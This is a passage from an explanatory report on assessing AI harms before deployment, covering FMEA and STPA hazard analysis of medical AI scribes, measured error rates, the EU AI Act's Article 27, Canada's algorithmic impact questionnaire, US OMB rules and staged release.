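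Tantalaki and colleagues draw on anticipatory governance, a school of thought about managing new technology that aims to explore plausible effects early, not to predict the future with certainty. An incomplete list of harms can still be useful, just as a doctor can usefully ask about allergies without knowing every possible cause of a rash.

The reply is sound, but if a list makes no predictions, later events can't show that it was wrong, and a team could present almost any list as evidence of care. Buçinca and colleagues worry that people will use such tools to comply superficially with requirements. A team can reduce that risk by writing down which harms it considers most likely and what it would expect to see if they occurred.

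The objection also applies less strongly to a deployer with one use in mind than to the developer of a general-purpose model. The Home Office, for example, only had to consider its own use of GPT-4o.

Any list will still leave out some faults. In tests, the Kenyan health chatbot ended the session when a user with an urgent problem typed "thanks". Hardly anyone would think to list that in a grid, and the team found it by running conversations.

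## Hazard analysis applied to a generative AI tool

A hospital with a list of possible harms still has to decide which ones to deal with first and work out what would prevent them. Safety engineers address both questions through hazard analysis, a step-by-step study of how a system could cause harm, ideally done while the design can still change. Two of their best-known methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), from the 1940s, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from this century. Li and colleagues borrowed from both to sort their 499 incidents. An AI scribe makes a good worked example because researchers have already recorded many of its errors.

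### Scoring the ways a scribe can fail

In an FMEA, a team goes through a process one step at a time and lists the ways each step could go wrong, called failure modes. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the procedure, the team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how likely the failure is to happen. Detection is how hard the failure would be to notice, so a 10 means that almost nobody would spot it. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

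$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The team proposes remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers. For a scribe, part of the analysis might look like this, with illustrative scores:

| Step | Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the speech | A word comes out as gibberish | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Write the note | "No" disappears from "no nerve damage" | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
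| Write the note | The note omits a request for a repeat prescription | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |

Multiplying severity by occurrence gives similar results for the garbled word (18) and the dropped negation (24). Their detection scores differ more, because a doctor notices gibberish at once but may well miss a plausible false diagnosis, such as the demyelination in the Healthwatch case. If the hospital added software that compared every negation in the draft with the transcript, the team might lower the dropped negation's detection score from 8 to 4, which would halve the product of all three scores to 96.

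A team that trusts the human check too much can therefore rank a serious risk too low. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes a simplified FMEA of a medical AI system. In one entry, a clinician misinterprets the data because the AI's output was faulty. The entry scores 6 for occurrence, 10 for severity and only 2 for detection, which multiply to 120. With the detection score of 8 used here for a dropped negation, the product would be 480, twice the highest number in the table.

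FMEA began with machinery, and a team could easily list only software faults in the table. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI-FMEA, a version that also covers human and organisational causes, such as automation bias and unclear rules about whom to alert. For a scribe, this would add a row for a doctor signing a note without reading it.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

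The three scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. In the table above, the missing prescription request narrowly outranks the dropped negation. If the severity scale had one more grade between 5 and 8, the false diagnosis caused by the dropped negation would score 9 instead of 8. Its product would be 216, and it would move to the top even though nothing about the scribe had changed.

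*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both equal 192, although the first score describes a frequent nuisance and the second a rarer but serious harm. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first score and 24 to the second.

Shebl and colleagues also compared FMEA results with real incidents. Two teams in an English hospital trust had analysed the use of two antibiotics. The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents, and 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. The teams also expected failures to happen much more often than the database suggested. They may have been closer to the truth on that point, because staff don't report every incident, but under-reporting doesn't explain why they missed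 omitted doses.

Shebl and colleagues still recommend FMEA for mapping a process, but not as the only basis for setting priorities. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* keeps the multiplication because it gives a structured way to compare risks, and uses a spreadsheet that non-technical staff can audit. That is a reasonable defence of a rough sorting tool, but a transparent calculation is no more accurate than its input scores. *Prioritization of Medical Errors in Patient Safety Management* replaces the product with fuzzy sets, which let experts express uncertainty instead of committing to one number.

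A hospital with good records could use counts instead of ranks. Suppose an audit finds a dropped negation in 20 of every 10,000 drafts, and doctors miss 70% of them, so 14 reach the record. Garbled words appear in 400 of every 10,000 drafts, but doctors miss only 2%, so 8 reach the record. These products are meaningful because they are numbers of notes. The team still has to judge how much worse a false diagnosis is than a garbled word.

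### Counting and grading a scribe's errors

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, produced counts for the first half of that calculation. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of mock GP consultations, and varied the prompts and workflow that GPT-4 used to write the notes. Fifty doctors helped check the notes; two compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

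| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the 191) | 286 (16.7% of the 1,712) |

An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, although, as Asgari and colleagues stress, an individual hallucination was more likely to be major than an individual omission. The 450 notes had roughly two major omissions for every three notes and one major hallucination for every five. The headline percentages obscure this because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, while the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences.

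The team then graded the major errors by a method adapted from medical-device certification. The method has five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic, based on the injury and on whether it affects one patient or several, and five levels of likelihood, from under 1% to over 90%. A grid assigns a level of risk to each combination of harm and likelihood. This avoids multiplying ranks, but someone still has to decide how to weigh harm against likelihood in each cell.

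The grid has no score for how easily an error is detected, so an error that any doctor would correct gets the same grade as an equally harmful and common one that most would miss. Asgari and colleagues recognise this problem in their discussion. False negations made up 30% of the hallucinations, and they call these the most concerning kind, partly because a later reader cannot tell which version is true.

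The counts were useful for comparing designs. A revised prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 per 25 notes, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, although the step sounds like a safeguard. One design produced no major omissions, but with only 25 notes, that result is compatible with a major omission in up to 11% of notes. In another experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

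All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells a scribe, and two of them scored the clinical impact of the errors. A promotional reprint of Asgari and colleagues advertises the framework as part of every Tortus deployment. This conflict of interest matters most for the grades of harm, which rest on judgement. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47%, the same as the Tortus figure, to 61.6%. But Tortus also analysed risks to patients, which only one of the 30 studies in the review did.

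### Starting from the loss

STPA is based on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's insight that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). An analyst using STPA therefore starts from the losses to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them.

1. The analyst names the losses and the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss. For a scribe, one loss is a patient receiving the wrong treatment. The matching hazard is a false or incomplete record that staff believe a doctor has checked.
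2. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. The hospital sets the length of appointments and chooses the scribe. The doctor decides whether a draft enters the record. The record then guides the next clinician, the pharmacist and the receptionist. In the other direction, the doctor sees the draft, and the hospital sees the minutes saved and any complaints.
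3. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be missing, wrong, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. The analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen and writes requirements to prevent it.

### Signing the note

The doctor's signature is the control action that matters most here, because it turns a draft into a record that others rely on.

| How signing could be unsafe | Example |
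|---|---|
| Missing | The doctor forgets to sign, and the next clinician finds no note |
| Wrong | The doctor signs a draft that has lost the word "no" |
| Mistimed | The doctor signs after seeing twelve more patients and no longer remembers this one clearly |
| Too short or too long | The doctor reads only the first few lines, or spends so long on one note that the others get no attention |

A signature takes an instant, so the last row concerns the review that should come before it.

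The next task is to explain why a competent doctor would do any of this. To judge a draft, the doctor has only the text and a fading memory of the consultation. The doctor learns of a missed error only if somebody complains, and can easily mistake months without complaints for months without errors. Meanwhile the hospital sees the minutes saved and may book more patients, which leaves less time for review. Three requirements follow:

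- The software must link each diagnosis, medicine and allergy in the draft to the words in the transcript that support it. It must also list medical details from the transcript that the draft leaves out, since links alone cannot reveal an omission.
- The software must ask for a signature before the doctor opens the next patient's record, and must hold back letters and test orders until the doctor signs.
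- The hospital must regularly give doctors practice drafts containing known errors and tell them how many they caught. This supplies the feedback that ordinary work lacks.

A hospital can test whether a product meets each of these. Vaguer requirements are of little use to a designer. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to doctors working with diagnostic AI. One of its initial constraints is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system, which is too vague to build. The paper then derives more concrete guidelines and an interface that presents several explanations of the AI's output, with disagreement between them as a warning sign. The evaluation tested how consistent the explanations were, which does not show that doctors catch more mistakes.

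Hagiwara and colleagues also list the opposite hazard, in which a doctor distrusts the system too much. The requirements for a scribe could themselves create hazards. For example, a doctor who has to sign each note before seeing the next patient may sign without reading it when the clinic is running late. The analyst therefore has to ask the same questions about each new requirement.

### Harm without a failure

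Suppose a patient tells a doctor about violence at home. The scribe records it accurately. The doctor reads the draft carefully and signs it promptly, and the hospital's software publishes the note in the patient's app, as designed. The patient's partner, who knows the password, reads the note.

An FMEA team reviewing these steps would have no failure to score, because each step worked. An STPA team that began with the loss of a patient's privacy would look for the action that exposed the secret, and would see that signing a note also publishes it. The remedy is to let the doctor sign without publishing. A good FMEA team might think of this too, especially if one member had worked with victims of abuse, but the procedure would not lead them to it.

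*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) identifies a similar hazard in a system being developed in the Netherlands to predict sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a clinician trusted or misread an imperfect alert. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alerts, the software is in effect directing them, even if everyone still calls it decision support.

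The adapted version of STPA also covers hazards that appear when an AI system changes after launch. For example, an AI scribe's supplier might replace the underlying model while doctors keep checking for the old model's mistakes.

### Trying the methods on AI

In their text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to software that generates pictures from written prompts. They interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists, then carried out an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages.

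| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the model into a product | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams. For instance, the staff responsible for ethics and safety might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. The FMEA did not reveal this problem because it covered the filtering steps, and sending the requirements was not one of them.

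The similar totals are weak evidence of which method is better. The lists were not exhaustive, and one person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could carry over to the next. Nobody followed a product to see which of the predicted failures occurred. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and experts might have found more.

In interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), 30 practitioners at six companies had mixed reactions to the methods. They liked having a structured procedure, but some doubted that anyone could score the likelihood of a social harm, and others asked how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. One product manager said the processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour,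 and the practitioners had not tried the methods on a project. Martelaro and colleagues, in a smaller study that the paper cites, were more sceptical and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

A hospital that plans only one use largely avoids the problem of general-purpose models, but neither method can show whether that use is worthwhile. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it would not address the objection to automating the task at all.

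Hospital staff can do a hazard analysis themselves. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, four physicists, a trainee physicist and two specialists in planning radiation doses analysed their own clinic's new equipment. They began before the clinic first used it on a patient and continued through its first year of use. Unlike a radiotherapy department, a GP surgery doesn't usually employ physicists, so it would probably need help from its supplier or a national body.

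Language models can reduce the work of hazard analysis. The 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* reports that they speed up the drafting of an FMEA and suggest new failures, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes an STPA of one such tool. The STPA treats the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. Analysing the tool makes sense because a generated hazard analysis can read as well as a scribe's note and still omit an important hazard.

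## Impact assessments that governments and standards bodies ask for

Premortems and hazard analyses are usually voluntary, but governments require impact assessments for some uses of AI. These assessments examine and document, before deployment, whom a system may affect and how. The EU's AI Act requires them, Canada uses a scored questionnaire, and the United States requires its federal agencies to conduct them.

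### The six parts of an Article 27 assessment

The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and lists many of them in Annex III, including uses in education, employment, credit, policing and asylum. Article 27 requires some deployers of these systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. According to *Article 27* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

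Suppose that an asylum agency in an EU country wanted a summarisation tool like the Home Office's. Its assessment would need six parts:

| What the deployer must describe | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Caseworkers read the summary before deciding a claim |
| How long and how often it will use the system | For every interview, from January onwards |
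| The people likely to be affected | Claimants, particularly those who speak through an interpreter |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A summary leaves out a threat, and the agency refuses the claim |
| How people will oversee the system | Caseworkers compare the summary with the transcript |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | Correct the file, reopen the decision and hear complaints |

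The agency would then have to send the results to the national regulator, on a template that the EU's AI Office has to supply, but it would not need the regulator's permission. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, but has to update its assessment when any of the six answers changes.

The fifth answer, on human oversight, is the weakest part of the design. The agency has to describe its oversight, but it doesn't have to show that caseworkers catch faulty summaries. Article 27 also doesn't require the agency to state the benefit it expects or to ask claimants what they think.

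### Why the duty starts in December 2027

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force a week earlier postponed it. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

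The Act will apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, with one exception. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An asylum agency that launched its tool in November 2027 could therefore put off the assessment for nearly three years. By then its caseworkers would depend on the tool, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests the tool would be much harder to change.

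The amending law also lets a deployer copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves work, but a privacy assessment may be of little help in judging whether caseworkers trust a summary too much.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments fill in a questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards they must adopt. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures a department takes to reduce the risk. The risk questions carry up to 169 points:

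| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

A department can earn up to 77 points for mitigation. If it earns at least 80% of them (62 points), it can take 15% off its risk score; otherwise it gets no reduction. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

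The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then sets the safeguards for each level in its Appendix C. These were some of the main ones before the government amended the directive in June 2025:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may |
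| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must |

A Level III system also needed approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

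Suppose a system scores 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the system's score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the system would stay in Level III, where the rules in the table require a person to make the final decision. Level II has no such requirement.

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. The data questions account for almost a third of the risk points, and a department using a commercial language model may know little about the data behind it.

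Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so they can replace unknown answers. They must publish the final version and review it on a schedule. Article 27 does not require them to publish the whole assessment, although another part of the Act requires public authorities to put a summary in an EU database. The public cannot see the entries on policing and asylum.

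### The American rules for high-impact AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for how federal agencies use AI in memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memo, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact, including patient diagnosis and the screening of job applicants, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

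Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback from the public. The assessment must use metrics or qualitative analysis to compare the system's expected benefit with the agency's existing process. It must also cover data quality, possible harms to privacy and civil rights, costs, and dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

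An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical work, and small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The exemption makes sense because agencies use pilots to gather the evidence for an assessment. But it would also allow a pilot like the Home Office's to begin without an assessment.

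### Voluntary guidance from NIST and ISO

The US standards institute, NIST, published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. Two of the risks, "confabulation" (NIST's word for hallucination) and "human-AI configuration" (which includes automation bias), closely fit AI scribes and the asylum tool. A hospital that worked through the profile would therefore have to consider both errors in the drafts and doctors who stop checking those drafts.

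ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, explains how an organisation can carry out and document an impact assessment. It covers when to assess a system, who should take part, and how to record benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. Any deployer can use the standard, but it creates no legal duty. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

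### Scoring benefits beside harms

Assessments that list only harms can make almost any system look like a bad idea. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) pairs ten categories of harm with ten categories of benefit, such as physical injury with physical health and lost opportunities with access to opportunities. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wrote it with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The framework is for regulators deciding which uses of AI deserve their attention, not for deployers completing an assessment.

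The regulator rates each harm on eight factors. Four concern severity: how acute the harm is, how many people it reaches, whether it falls disproportionately on one group, and how long it lasts. The other four concern likelihood: how probable the harm is, how frequent it is, how hard it is to detect in time, and whether people can opt out. It rates benefits on six of these factors, because detection and opting out don't apply. It can use words such as "low" and "high", or numbers from 1 to 5, and then combine the ratings.

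The result can depend on how the regulator combines the scores. Suppose a scribe scores 4 for physical health, because doctors see more patients, and 4 for psychological health, because they are less exhausted. It scores 5 for physical injury, because a false diagnosis could kill, and 2 for psychological injury. Total benefits exceed total harms by 8 to 7 if the regulator adds up the scores, but the scribe needs a closer look if the regulator flags any harm above 4. The framework permits both rules. It warns that a 4 is not exactly twice a 2, but it also suggests averages and totals, which have the same weakness as FMEA's multiplied ranks.

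A total of benefits and harms also hides who gains and who loses. Rating the asylum tool's harm to claimants as disproportionate would capture some of this, but a regulator could still offset a claimant's wrongful refusal against the time a caseworker saves. The comparison is still worth making, because a hospital that rejects an AI scribe over its errors keeps the errors and exhaustion of its present system, and only an assessment that includes benefits would show this.

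### Would they have covered these uses?

All three official schemes mainly target public bodies that make decisions about individuals. They fit an asylum tool fairly well, but they would not cover many other uses that have caused harm.

| Use | EU, Article 27 | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scribe | No | No, in an ordinary hospital | Possibly, in a federal hospital |
| Family's courtroom video | No | No | No |
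| Synthetic survey | Probably not | Not if a private firm runs it | Not if a private firm runs it |
| School tutor | Only if it evaluates pupils | No, in a provincial school | No, in a local school |

Article 27 does not cover the scribe, whether or not it counts as a medical device. The article applies only to uses listed in Annex III, and an ordinary scribe is not listed there. If its maker claims that it helps with diagnosis, the scribe may become a medical device. The National Law Review notes that AI in medical devices falls under the Act's rules for regulated products. The manufacturer would then face more scrutiny, but the hospital would still not have to assess how its doctors use the drafts. Privacy law would normally require the hospital to assess how patients' data is handled.

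In the United States, OMB's rules don't cover private hospitals, but they do cover those run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. An AI scribe in a VA hospital is high-impact if its note is a principal basis for treatment. It can be high-impact even if a doctor signs the note, because OMB's memo applies the term to uses with or without human oversight.

None of these schemes would have required Pelkey's family to do an impact assessment, because they were private individuals. The AI Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, and its category for courts covers tools that judges use, not material that the parties submit. OMB's 2024 memo listed copying a person's likeness without consent, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. The current memo does not, but both apply only to federal agencies.

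A synthetic survey falls outside these assessments because it doesn't decide any individual's case. Annex III of the EU AI Act has no category for opinion research. It covers systems meant to influence voters, but not campaign-planning tools whose output voters never see. If a government department designed a benefit around a synthetic survey, a mistake could affect thousands of people, yet an official could still argue that the survey had only informed a policy.

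Whether the law covers an AI school tutor depends mainly on how it defines the tutor's task. Annex III covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a pupil does next, so a tutor that marks work and picks the next exercise would probably qualify. GPT Base, which only answered questions, probably would not, even though pupils who used it did worse in the exam. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) reports that the current American memo dropped a wide variety of education uses from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. That change affects few classrooms, because states and local districts run most American schools.

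The asylum tool is a better fit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only support a decision, so a summary for caseworkers should count. The EU's list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum claims, but the Act exempts some systems that only do a "preparatory task" and pose no significant risk, and a supplier could argue that summarising is one. OMB's list covers risk assessments of people seeking asylum, so a supplier could make a similar argument there.

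### What happened after the American deadline

There are no completed Article 27 assessments yet because the duty to conduct them has not begun. The most informative recent evidence comes from the United States, where agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with OMB's requirements or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done.

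Agencies did stop using some systems. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the requirements, and NASA said it had removed such uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. These are the agencies' own accounts, and they don't show whether an assessment had found a danger or the paperwork was unfinished.

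Agencies kept using other systems but stopped classifying them as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system, and the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools. This may have been right, since an office assistant that drafts emails has little effect on decisions. But the same assistant could also be used to summarise a disciplinary file, and a single label for the whole tool can't distinguish the two uses.

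The quality of the reviews also varied. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied to FedScoop nor posted updated inventories.

Reclassification has continued since the deadline. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's list presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision, but an agency would need to test for automation bias to know whether a person does.

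Canada has a longer record with its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for federal agencies. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans have used it. Officials have repeatedly revised the questionnaire and told Kaye it was a work in progress. A consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the problems. These sources don't establish whether the questionnaire has prevented harm. To find out, researchers would have to compare the published answers with what happened after the systems launched.

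Affected people have little guaranteed influence in any of the three schemes. In Canada, consultation accounts for at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score zero for it and still get the full 15% reduction by earning 62 of the other 67. American agencies must give users and the public a way to submit feedback "where appropriate", and a comment box could meet that requirement.

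### Box-ticking and its defenders

Critics can fairly call much of this box-ticking. Deployers assess their own systems, and in the United States the "independent" reviewer works for the agency deploying the system. The EU's template may include an automated tool to simplify compliance, so deployers could end up filling in the form with software.

Supporters reply that the forms affect how people experience government. The Federation of American Scientists argues that federal AI governance shapes whether people meet a helpful tool or "an unaccountable gatekeeper". Friedler and Selbst add that officials need something between broad principles and daily decisions. They also point out, correctly, that the Trump administration kept most of the structure it inherited, though Friedler helped with the earlier memo and so has a stake in its reputation. The rules also require agencies to find out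 which AI systems they have, and the published inventories let FedScoop spot NASA's missing review.

The case for impact assessments is strongest where they have consequences. The Department of Labor and NASA had a reason to withdraw systems because OMB's memo required them to comply or stop using them, whereas a deployer under Article 27 of the EU AI Act mainly has to describe its plans and notify a regulator. OMB's memo also requires testing before launch, but lets the agency choose the test.

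## Defining success and testing it in stages

A deployer that can choose its own test, as American agencies can, may choose one that its tool is sure to pass. Doing so is harder if the deployer has written down before launch which result would count as success and which would end the project. It can then use staged release, widening the tool's use or loosening oversight only when the tool has met set conditions.

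### What to write down before launch

A hospital planning to introduce an AI scribe might commit itself to a statement like this:

For three months, a randomly chosen half of the hospital's doctors will use the scribe. They should spend at least 15 fewer minutes a day on notes than the other half, and the share of their signed notes containing an error that could change a patient's treatment should be no higher. Auditors will report these errors separately for patients who need an interpreter. The hospital will also ask both groups' patients whether they held anything back. It will withdraw the scribe if the doctors using it have serious errors in two more notes per 100 than the other doctors, or if one of the scribe's errors severely injures a patient.

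The statement names two outcomes because minutes saved are only a proxy for better care. Patients who need an interpreter have a separate figure because a scribe could serve them badly without changing the average much. The question about holding back covers a harm that an audit of notes would miss.

The hospital compares the scribe with doctors who write their own notes during the same three months, and it counts the doctors' mistakes too. Any scribe would look dangerous if compared with a perfect note. If the hospital compared this spring with last winter, it might credit the scribe with improvements caused by a quieter season.

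The stopping rule needs numbers because by the end of the trial the hospital may have signed a contract and the doctors will have got used to the scribe. It also has to describe a result the trial could detect. If 2% of doctors' own notes contain a serious error, auditors would have to check at least 1,100 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%.

### When the measure improves and the outcome gets worse

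A proxy is useful only while it is correlated with the outcome, and a tool can end that correlation by changing the proxy directly. GPT Base raised practice scores because pupils could copy its answers, but their exam scores fell.

The share of patients who seek care elsewhere after a visit may be a poor measure of a clinic's success. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. When a reviewing physician judged that the clinic had prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when the medicines were all appropriate. The researchers suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a clinic that aimed to keep its patients from going elsewhere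 could probably do so by handing out unnecessary antibiotics.

The choice of grader can also affect the result. Korom and colleagues tested AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to read clinicians' notes and warn of possible mistakes. Visits with the tool had 13% fewer treatment errors when physicians graded them and 21.5% fewer when the language model GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest one possible explanation is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. The clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one language model, so grading by another may have undercounted their errors.

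### Expected harm from 1,000 notes

A deployer can estimate the harm from a tool's errors by multiplying four quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times e \times m \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of uses, *e* is the error rate, *m* is the share of errors that people miss, and *h* is the average harm from a missed error.

Fox and colleagues found errors in 31.3% of the scribe notes they studied. At that rate, 313 of every 1,000 notes would contain errors. Nobody has reliably measured how many of these flawed notes a doctor would catch, but if doctors caught 60%, about 125 would enter the record. If one in 50 of those led to a wrong treatment, the scribe's errors would cause two or three wrong treatments per 1,000 notes.

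The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues found errors in about 28% to 97% of the same notes, depending on the reviewer's instructions, so the number of flawed notes entering the record would range from 112 to 388. The expected harm should vary less than that, because a stricter reviewer mostly adds trivial errors, which lower the average harm. The hospital therefore has to use the same definition of an error for *e*, *m* and *h*.

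It then has to subtract the errors that doctors' own notes would have contained. Palm and colleagues' raters found hallucinations in 20% of physicians' notes. If that rate is right, 1,000 notes written without a scribe would include 200 with hallucinations, and whether the scribe made the record better or worse would depend on how many of its errors doctors caught.

| Share of the scribe's flawed notes that doctors catch | Flawed notes entering the record | Difference from 200 |
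|---|---|---|
| 60% | 125 | 75 fewer |
| 36% | 200 | None |
| 25% | 235 | 35 more |

The bottom row is plausible. In Bergman and colleagues' study, clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes as an automated reviewer did. The comparison is rough because Palm's raters looked only for hallucinations, while Fox and colleagues also counted omissions. A hospital would need to audit both kinds of note by the same standard.

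The hospital can then compare the time AI scribes save with the flawed notes that remain after doctors review them. One study found that scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation a day. At 20 patients a day, a doctor takes 50 days to produce 1,000 notes and saves about 13 hours over that time. If doctors catch 60% of the flawed notes, the hospital gains those hours and better records. If they catch 25%, it gets one additional flawed note for every 23 minutes saved. Someone then has to decide whether it is fair to save doctors time by leaving patients with more flawed notes.

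### From silent running to sampling

Staged release lets a deployer replace assumed numbers like these with measured ones while few people are at risk.

Testing can begin with silent running, also called shadow mode. The tool processes real cases, but nobody sees its output until staff compare it with the decisions people made. This measures the tool's error rate without exposing anyone to the errors. It can't measure how many of those errors people would miss, because nobody is relying on the tool yet.

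Next, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. Planting errors in the outputs is a better test of this review than tracking how often the reviewer agrees with the tool, as deployers often do, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees every time.

Once the tool has done well enough, its outputs can take effect immediately, with a person reviewing each one soon afterwards. Errors now reach people, so this stage suits tasks where a mistake does little damage before someone can correct it.

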